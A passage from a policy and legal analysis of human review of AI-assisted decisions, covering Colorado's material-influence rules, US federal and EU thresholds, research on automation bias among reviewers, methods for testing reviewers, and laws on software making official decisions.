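|---|---|---|
| Sees 82, reads nothing else and refuses | Material influence | Material influence |
| Sees 82, reads the file for ten minutes and refuses | Probably material influence | Probably not, if the file supports refusal and the landlord can prove her review |
| Reads the file, records a refusal, then sees 82 | Landlord can rebut the presumption | Landlord can rebut the presumption |
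| Sees 82, reads the file and accepts the applicant | No presumption | No presumption |

Under Standard 1, no amount of reading by the officer in the second row would fully show that her judgment was independent, because she saw the score first and her decision matches it. The landlord would need other persuasive evidence. Under Standard 2, her spending ten minutes on the rental history may be enough.

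Neither standard measures how much the score influenced her. To measure that, the landlord would need to know what she would have done with the same file and a score of 12. If she would have accepted the applicant, the score of 82 decided the case, even though she read every page and found reasons to refuse. Under Standard 2, the score could still count as trivial, because a file with a few late payments may be consistent with either result. The opposite error occurs under Standard 1 when an officer would have refused the applicant whatever the score.

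The third row has the best evidence and adds very little work. The officer spends the same ten minutes on the file, but the software hides the score until she enters a provisional decision. If she changes her decision after seeing the score, the record contains both versions, and the landlord can see which applicants the score affected.

### The rule adopted in November

The attorney general's office chose Standard 2 in a revised draft on 6 October and adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Rule 6.2 presumes material influence if, before or while deciding, the deployer (the organisation using the system) looked at an output such as a score or recommendation about a person.

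The evidence that can rebut the presumption includes:

- an independent review or analysis of substantial information other than the output
- the time reasonably necessary for that review
- the authority to carry it out, and expertise in the subject
- a decision that was not consistent with the output.

In Staney's account, the presumption no longer depends on whether the output matches the outcome, but a mismatch is one way to rebut it. This would make the presumption wider than in August, because it would also cover an officer who saw the score of 82 and accepted the applicant. The change matters little for refusals that follow the score and more for mixed results, such as when an officer ignores a recommendation to refuse but raises the deposit.

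In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The law still presumes that the score had a material influence, but the employer can probably rebut this if it has evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut the presumption if the manager relies only on a ranked list and gives the job to whoever is first on it.

The officer with the 82 is in much the same position as the first manager. Her landlord would need a record of which documents she opened, how long she spent on them, and her training and authority. Officer 14 opened only the draft, so her 40-second approval would fail on the first item. The Act requires deployers to keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance for at least three years, compared with the EU AI Act's minimum of six months for logs.

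Business groups object to the presumption itself. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October version "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption, so a more accurate tool would trigger it more often. The Chamber wanted the rules to depend instead on what the reviewer examined and whether she could change the result. It also wanted an exemption for tools that only apply cut-offs that people have chosen.

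Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, as the two housing officers show. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer is better able to do that because it has the logs, while the rejected candidate has only a letter. The proposed replacement is also flawed, because a reviewer can examine a great deal and still be strongly influenced by the score.

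In July, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made a broader request that general-purpose AI tools be presumed to fall outside the Act if a human "retains full decision authority", even when staff refer to the output (CCIA, 2026). This would undo most of the test. Officer 14, for example, had full authority when she approved a refusal based on a number she hadn't checked.

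EPIC, a privacy organisation, by contrast joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging stronger rules, and its counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing on 26 October. These groups have reason to be dissatisfied with the choice of Standard 2, because an employer with good paperwork can now argue that a score was trivial when it in fact tipped the decision. The candidate would then get none of the Act's notices, and because she would not know that there had been a score, she would have little chance of finding out what had happened.

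Enforcement is uncertain for now. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and he must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation first. According to the compliance company KPA, the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law on 27 April. KPA thinks the new Act largely overtook the dispute, but Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, and Staney both describe enforcement as still on hold. Staney adds that the hold lasts until two weeks after the judge's decision, and that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final on 3 December.

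The attorney general's office seems to expect to enforce the new Act eventually. Crenshaw quotes the office as saying it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. Landlords would be unwise to skip record-keeping because of the order, since they can't create evidence of a January review after the hold ends.

### "A principal basis" in US federal agencies

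US federal agencies have a higher threshold. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, classes an AI use as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use that meets this definition is high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

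Readers could disagree about what "a principal basis" means. The "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one, so a score could qualify alongside an interview. An agency that reads the phrase as "the main reason" would exclude many scores that affect results. Agencies also classify their own systems. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency can determine in writing that a particular system with a listed use is not high-impact.

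The immigration enforcement agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used a "Hurricane Score", a machine-learning rating of how likely someone under supervision is to abscond. The department says officers consider the score with other information when they decide how closely to supervise a person. Critics of how the department classifies its AI tools object that calling a tool's output one factor among several doesn't show how much it affects the decision.

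DHS could largely settle whether the score is a principal basis for supervision decisions by hiding it from officers in a random selection of reviews. If they chose much the same levels of supervision without it, DHS's description would be fair. If the levels changed substantially, the score would be a principal basis on any sensible reading, however many other documents were in the file. Outsiders can't run this test, which is a good reason not to leave the classification entirely to the agency that wants to use the tool.

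### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also uses material influence, but as part of an exemption. Annex III lists uses that are normally high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

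Under the article, this can apply when the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or performs a preparatory task for an assessment. It never applies if the system profiles people. The provider assesses whether the system qualifies and must document that assessment.

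The exemption doesn't cover the urgency model at step 4, because scoring someone's need from her health and household circumstances is profiling. It is much more likely to cover the extraction model at step 2, because reading monthly pay off a payslip turns unstructured data into structured data, which the Act's introductory text gives as an example of a narrow procedural task.

But step 2 settled the refused applicant's case, because the income rule used the model's inflated pay figure. The office handling her case could argue that extraction is procedural by nature, and she could reply that this output materially influenced her result. On the better reading, a task loses the exemption when its output goes straight into a rule that decides eligibility without anyone checking it. A provider that relies on the exemption should at least find out what its customers do with the output.

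These thresholds can produce different answers on the same facts. One of Colorado's August examples is an employer that gives an AI score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. The table applies each test to that employer, assuming for the federal test that the employer is a US agency. No court has ruled on these facts.

| Test | Does it cover the AI score? |
|---|---|
| "Draws strongly" (SCHUFA) | Doubtful, if good interviews often outweigh a poor score |
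| Material influence (Colorado) | Yes, because no other factor played a significantly larger role |
| "A principal basis" (OMB) | Arguable; it is one of two equal bases |
| High-risk use (EU AI Act) | Yes, because scoring a candidate is profiling |

Giving interviewer and AI scores equal weight doesn't guarantee them equal influence. If the interviewers give nearly every candidate between 70 and 75 while the AI scores range from 20 to 95, the AI scores will determine almost the entire ranking.

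### Summaries that settle the case

Colorado excludes tools that staff use "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information that a person then reviews as part of administrative work. Without this exclusion, an office that used software to translate a letter or sort its post might have to notify every applicant, and people would soon stop reading the notices.

But a summary can determine the outcome of a case without recommending anything. Suppose a landlord's three-page reference for a housing applicant says that she fell three months behind with her rent because a benefit payment was delayed, and that she repaid everything within a week of receiving it. The AI summary reads "Tenant was three months in arrears in 2025." This is true, and contains no score or opinion. An officer will probably refuse her if they read only the summary, but probably not if they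 read the full reference.

The Colorado rules address part of this problem. Both August standards define "other inference", one of the outputs that can trigger the presumption, as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" reached by the technology. It would therefore be hard to argue that a summary calling the applicant an unreliable payer only presents information. The definition doesn't cover omissions, which are harder to notice because nothing on the screen is wrong.

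Drafting, also on the list, is even harder to classify. The housing agent's output at step 5 is a draft, but it is also a recommendation to refuse. If every draft were exempt, an office could avoid the law by having its system write refusal letters instead of displaying the word "refuse". The word "solely" should prevent that, because a tool that proposes the outcome does more than draft. A tool that only turns an officer's own decision into a clear letter would still count as drafting.

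Routing needs the same care, because the Act excludes routine triage and administrative routing from its definition of consequential decisions only where they don't materially influence access to a service. Sending an application to the benefits team instead of the housing team is routine, but it is close to a refusal if the application goes into a queue that staff won't reach before the available homes are gone.

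The exclusion is therefore defensible for tools that help an officer use the evidence, but not for tools whose output replaces it. How often officers open the source document is a better guide to the difference than whether they have access to it, because officer 14 had a link to the payslip and didn't use it. If logs record officers opening the original letter in 90% of cases, the summary mostly helps them find the evidence, but if they open it in only 5%, the office is in practice using the summary as the evidence for its decisions.

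An office could check this by taking 50 cases a month at random and having a second officer decide them from the full documents, without the summaries. Officers will sometimes disagree even when neither uses a summary, so the office would need another 50 cases in which both work from the full documents. If the officers disagree in 8 of the first 50 cases but only 2 of the second 50, the summaries are probably changing results, although with samples this small the office would need several months of checks to be confident.

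## What human reviewers do with machine recommendations

The housing office relies on its officers to catch the AI's mistakes before a letter goes out. An officer can fail by approving a wrong recommendation or by changing a right one. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it, produces wrong approvals. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of earlier research, separates errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a reluctance to follow machine advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

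Review makes decisions more accurate only if officers correct more errors than they add. In some experiments and workplaces they clearly do, but in others review leaves accuracy unchanged or reduces it.

### Hiring and lending professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited them in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how good each choice was and paid the professionals accordingly.

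About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind it was, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Bankers with the generic AI got back 110 points for every 100 they lent, compared with 109 for bankers without AI. They would have got back 120 by following every recommendation. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported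 Decision-Making*, the conference version of the study, concludes that the results show algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

This weak influence still changed which groups did well. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the generic AI, they favoured men and also chose Italians less often. With the fair AI, the difference between men and women disappeared. The professionals gained nothing from the AI's ability to predict performance but took on some of its discrimination. In interviews afterwards, 13 of them put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

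Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to the housing office. The researchers didn't test their models on a separate set of applicants, so they may have overestimated how much the professionals would have gained by following the recommendations. The professionals also saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI did, so they had no extra evidence to correct it with, whereas a housing officer has the payslip.

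Other people follow AI much more closely, so there is no general rate at which people defer to machines. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring experiment in which people chose equally between groups without AI, but chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time.

### Doctors who received wrong answers

Researchers often test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some in the recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73%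 for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. A simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals did compare performance with and without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice helped them a great deal, while incorrect advice reduced their accuracy below its unaided level.

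Experience partly protects reviewers against wrong AI recommendations. In an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

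A reviewer who agrees with a wrong answer hasn't necessarily deferred to it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without an AI system. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings where pathologists used it, and their final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the diagnosis made without AI had also been wrong. The other 12 changed from right to wrong, while 477 readings changed from wrong to right. The AI mostly failed on slides that people also found difficult, so researchers without an unaided comparison could easily mistake such errors for automation bias.

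The experiment closest to the housing office's payslip problem involved greenhouse gas figures. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error. Workers caught 82% of the errors where a digit was wrong and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required applying the rules on what counts as an emission.

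Treating the applicant's back payment as monthly pay is an error of this last kind. An officer will notice it only if she remembers that a one-off payment isn't monthly pay. She has to open the document to notice the error, but she could open it and still approve the refusal.

### Social workers who knew more than the algorithm

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county. Teams of about five social workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The teams used the score in at least 73% of those decisions.

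Children in the families with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them effort on the family's history and let them concentrate on the current allegation and what had changed at home. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

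Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to model that comparison because letting an algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible, so this estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries. The fall in injuries is their main result, and very few studies of human review report a measured improvement in children's health.

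*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) provides similar, earlier evidence. It covers 11,802 reports to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where a fault in the family screening tool sometimes made it display the wrong score. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% if it wasn't. Staff had the caller's account and the county's records, and evidently noticed risks that the faulty score had missed.

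Staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high. The tool flagged the riskiest cases as "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. They resisted mistaken flags somewhat, investigating 57% of those cases compared with 66% of all flagged cases. A flag counted as mistaken if the model should have produced a score too low to trigger it, which doesn't mean the child was safe.

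Unlike the professionals in the European experiment, social workers in both places had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They also made the decision themselves, using a score as one piece of evidence, while the housing officer receives a finished refusal with reasons. Evidence about the social workers may therefore not apply to the housing officer.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a clinical trial of a chatbot that helps prepare patients' visits to specialists, gives weaker support. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors therefore probably weren't copying its assessments, although the result would be the same if they had barely used them.

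### Recruiters, insurers and users of agents

Outside experiments, human review can be minimal. For its 2026 work on recruitment, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked employers how they used automated hiring tools. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most said the tools only supported managers' decisions, but the evidence showed that they were using them to make solely automated decisions.

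In the ICO's case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but she reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. So in the same hiring round, she makes a human decision about the green candidates but not the red ones. The ICO frequently saw evidence of this pattern, but doesn't report how many employers or candidates it affected.

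This way of working hides the tool's mistaken rejections. If the tool marks a good candidate red, nobody reads their answers, so nobody finds the mistake. The manager meets only candidates the tool rated highly, and if the ones she hires do well, she will conclude that the tool works.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A software rule had selected the claims by comparing treatments with diagnoses. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, but if the figure is right, the doctors were approving the rule's output in bulk, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

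People also stop approving an AI agent's individual steps as they get used to it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may have moved from approving everything to watching and stepping in. This is a sensible way to supervise code that can be tested and undone, but a poor one for refusal letters, because the applicant may have lost a flat before anyone steps in.

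### Are people and AI better together?

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers comparing people working with generative AI to people working alone. People with AI did better by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

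Their earlier meta-analysis, from 2024, had found the same pattern in 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in those experiments, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. The 2026 results count against the hope that these losses were fading. That hope had some basis, because the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

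The averages hide very large differences between experiments, and some teams do better than either partner alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's advice did about 10% better than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 meta-analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

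These results undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system must make it safer. They don't show that an office should remove its officers, because an office can't know whether its model or its officers perform better until somebody has measured both.

### Two officers who agree with the AI 97% of the time

Offices often judge whether their reviewers are doing a proper job by how often the reviewers agree with the AI. A very high rate suggests that they approve everything, but a slightly lower rate doesn't show that they are reviewing properly.

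Suppose the housing agent is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A careful officer corrects 20 of the wrong recommendations but mistakenly changes 10 correct ones. A second officer changes 3% of recommendations at random without reading anything. A third approves every recommendation.

| | Careful officer | Random officer | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations changed | 30 | 30 | 0 |
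| AI errors corrected | 20 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Right recommendations changed | 10 | 28 or 29 | 0 |
| Errors left | 40 | about 77 | 50 |
| Agreement with the AI | 97% | 97% | 100% |

The first two officers have identical agreement rates, but one leaves nearly twice as many errors as the other. A manager who looked only at agreement would prefer the random officer to the one who approves everything, although the random officer does even worse. The same problem affects research. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measures automation bias in its parole experiment by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations, even though agreeing with a correct recommendation isn't a bias.

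The careful officer's value also depends on how good the AI is:

```
errors left = AI errors − errors corrected + right recommendations changed
```

Suppose the office installs a better agent that is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, and the officer works as before. She still catches 40% of the errors, now 4, and still changes about 1% of the correct recommendations, or about 10. That leaves about 16 errors (10 − 4 + 10), compared with 10 if she had approved everything. This is one way that adding a person can make a strong system worse, as in the meta-analyses. But her errors may be less serious than the agent's. For example, the office may prefer to wrongly accept ten people if that prevents four wrongful refusals.

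### Testing the reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that governments were relying on human oversight that nobody had shown to work. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works. A policy brief by Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human monitors only where they have proved effective for the case in question. In The Parliament Magazine, a group of researchers argued that EU law should require tests of human oversight (*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*).

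Later evidence supports part of Green's argument. The ICO's recruiters fit his description, but the child protection teams don't. This difference makes the demand for evidence more persuasive, because an office can't tell from the law or the job title which kind of reviewer it has.

Known test cases are the quickest way to find out. The office writes fictional applications, puts an error in the recommendation for each one, and adds the cases to the normal queue. Out of 20 errors, the careful officer should catch about 8 and the random officer none or one. The software must stop these cases before step 7 so that no letter goes out, and the fictional households must not take a place on the real register.

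The planted errors need to resemble real ones. If the office uses only mistyped digits, its officers may score around 80%, like the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and still miss most back payments. Test cases should also be rare, because an officer who finds an error in every second file will start looking harder than usual. Doctors in the Pakistan trial may have done the same, since half of the recommendations in one group were wrong.

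An officer replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong decision in only about 1% of cases. The office can't measure that rate with twenty planted errors; it would need hundreds of test files in which the recommendation is correct.

**Blind second decisions** fill that gap using real cases. A second officer decides a case from the documents, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision, and a third person settles any disagreement. Starting with the cases that the first officer changed is most efficient. The second officer would confirm about 20 of the careful officer's 30 changes, but only one or two of the random officer's. The office should mix in unchanged cases so that the second officer can't guess which ones were changed.

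The office also needs to recheck a random sample of all cases to find errors that the first officer missed. If it rechecks 100 cases a month, it should find about 4 errors left by the careful officer or 8 left by the random one, and that difference is too small to be sure about. After six months the totals would be about 24 and 46. At 17 minutes a case, the rechecks take 28 hours a month, or a tenth of the two officers' time.

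Recording an officer's judgement before the recommendation appears shows how the advice affected the officer's opinion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this design with medical experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. An agreement rate would not have distinguished the right switches from the wrong ones.

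The AI saves the officer little time this way, because she has to decide the case unaided first. An office could limit the practice to one case in ten, chosen at random. In those cases the officer can still benefit from good advice, which she couldn't do if the recommendation were hidden altogether.

### What improves review

The evidence that giving reviewers more time improves their decisions is thin. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate under pressure. Beck and colleagues found a simple correlation close to zero between time spent on the task and accuracy, though workers who spent longer were more accurate once the analysis allowed for other differences. These results suggest that once officers have had time to read the relevant documents, extra minutes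 do little unless they have something specific to check. Neither result supports leaving officers with 40 seconds.

*Changing the order of information* has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. This makes psychological sense, because an officer who has already written "accept" needs a reason to change her mind. But the pathology experts had also recorded their own estimates first, and they still gave up a correct one 38 times.

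*Reducing the effort of disagreeing* is harder to assess than summaries of the research suggest. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rightly cites as evidence that effort worsens automation bias. But the extra work also discouraged them from rejecting correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. An office that requires a written reason for every override can expect fewer overrides of both correct and incorrect recommendations. Whether that helps depends on which kind of error does more harm. For a refused applicant, it's usually an AI error that the officer fails to override.

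How caseload affects reviewers is poorly understood. The ICO's findings strongly suggest that managers with many applications skip the low-scoring ones, but the ICO didn't compare busy managers with less busy ones. A housing office could make that comparison by inserting the same test cases in quiet and busy weeks.

*Accountability* has some support from laboratory work. Around 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy. Money seems to help less. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it had no meaningful effect, though the bonus was only 75 pence. Neither experiment resembles the situation of an officer whose manager sees her decisions every week. If her manager judges her on speed or override rate, accountability could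 make her reviews worse.

*Specific warnings* have the most direct recent evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors six fictional patients and optional advice from ChatGPT, again with errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The researchers calculated these ratings from the assessments of three other language models. The doctors who saw them scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial was small, and it can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure. The lights would also fail whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

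Explanations help in some settings and not in others. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains in experiments where the AI explained its output, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. In the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Trusting the Tool* offers a plausible way to reconcile such results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, a picture of the payslip with the two amounts highlighted would make it easy to check whether an applicant is over the income limit, but a fluent paragraph explaining why wouldn't.

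*The choice of reviewer* also matters. Beck and colleagues found that workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public, but were not noticeably more willing to accept correct advice. Neither study shows that training would produce the same result, since sceptics and cadets differ from other people in many ways. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points.

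For the housing office, a specific warning would cost the least. A software rule could compare the pay on the form with the extracted figure and show the officer the form and the payslip side by side whenever the two amounts differ by more than 10%. She would then have a specific question and the evidence to answer it, so her position would be closer to that of the social workers than to that of someone looking at a finished letter.

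## Whether the official who signs has lawfully decided

If the applicant with the back payment challenged her refusal in court, the housing office would probably rely on officer 14's approval. Its argument would go like this:

1. The law gives the power to decide to an official.
2. The official signed the refusal.
3. Signing is deciding.
4. The refusal is therefore lawful.

Whether the official who signs has lawfully decided is a question of administrative law, the rules on how public bodies may use their powers. The answer can differ under data protection law. A refusal that an official properly reviewed isn't solely automated, but it is still unlawful if she had no power to make it or misread the rules. Each of the three premises can be false, and the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three are true, because courts often find that an official did decide, but unlawfully.

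### Who holds the power

Statutes usually give a power to a particular office, such as a minister, a tax commissioner or a council. Delegation means authorising somebody else to use that power, and it needs a legal basis because the legislature chose who should have it. In England, section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council, but it doesn't mention software. Ministers have more freedom, because English courts have let civil servants decide in a minister's name since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). But the court in that case assumed that the minister picks officials competent for the work and answers to Parliament for them.

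An officer who uses a calculator still makes the decision, so she has not delegated it. Similarly, the housing office needs no special power to run steps 2 to 5 as long as step 6 is a real decision. If the software's output takes effect without the officer's decision, the office needs a law that allows this. In *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017), a UK tax tribunal cancelled a penalty because the statute gave the power to an officer and a computer had imposed the penalty without one. Parliament responded with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets the tax authority do an officer's work by computer and also covers earlier cases.

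### Laws that let a machine decide

Germany has had a general rule on fully automated decisions since 2017, in section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. According to Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Discretion is a choice between outcomes, and a margin of appreciation is leeway in judging whether a legal condition is met. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report only a few practical examples so far, namely broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

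Because a separate provision must permit each use, lawmakers choose which procedures are suitable for automation, rather than the authority that would save staff time. The ban on automating discretionary decisions separates suitable from unsuitable procedures less precisely. A condition such as "prevailing public interest" may leave the authority no legal choice and still be too vague for a program to apply. Conversely, an official may formally have discretion but only one lawful option in a particular case, and automation may then be lawful.

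Germany's tax and social security codes have a looser test, allowing full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The tax code applies this test only to tax assessments. Bavaria's 2022 digital law requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings offline, but it contains neither of section 35a's conditions.

Austria's general procedure act is currently stricter and requires a person to approve each decision. The explanatory notes to a government bill from May 2026, the Bundeskanzleramt's *Erläuterungen*, describe this approval as an official act of will in the individual case. The bill would create a general legal basis for fully automated written decisions. According to its cover sheet, the Austrian Parliament's *Vorblatt*, the aim is to make such decisions possible wherever they seem useful and are technically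 feasible.

Some Australian statutes instead treat a computer's output as an official's decision. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, gives section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions that count as the Secretary's own. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 also lets a computer make decisions, provided an officer is responsible for operating it. These provisions give people a decision they can appeal against and an official who answers for it. But they attribute to the official a judgement that nobody made, and they have no equivalent of the German ban on discretion.

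The last column of the table imagines that each law covered the housing refusal and that no officer took part.

| Law | When software may decide alone | Could it have refused the applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | When a legal provision permits it and there is no discretion or leeway | Only if a housing law permitted it and the income limit had no exceptions |
| German tax and social security codes | When there is no reason for an official to handle the case | Doubtful, because the form and the extracted figure disagree |
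| Austria's current procedure act | Never | No |
| Australia's section 6A | When the Secretary has arranged for a program to decide | Yes, but the refusal would still have to follow the income rules |

Even if section 35a allowed the refusal, the German office could have broken another rule. Since 2017, an authority that uses automatic systems to issue decisions must consider relevant facts that the person supplied and the system would miss. The applicant wrote 2,600 on her form, but the income rule never used that number.

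German law is much less strict about systems that only advise officials. An office that may not automate a decision can therefore have software recommend the outcome and an officer sign the decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may then stop using the discretion the law gives them. Most legal scholars regard even a decision that breaches section 35a as unlawful but not void. It therefore stands until somebody challenges it, and a court may disregard the breach if it made no difference to the result.

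### How Robodebt multiplied one wrong rule

A computer can apply an incorrect rule even when the law lets it decide. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

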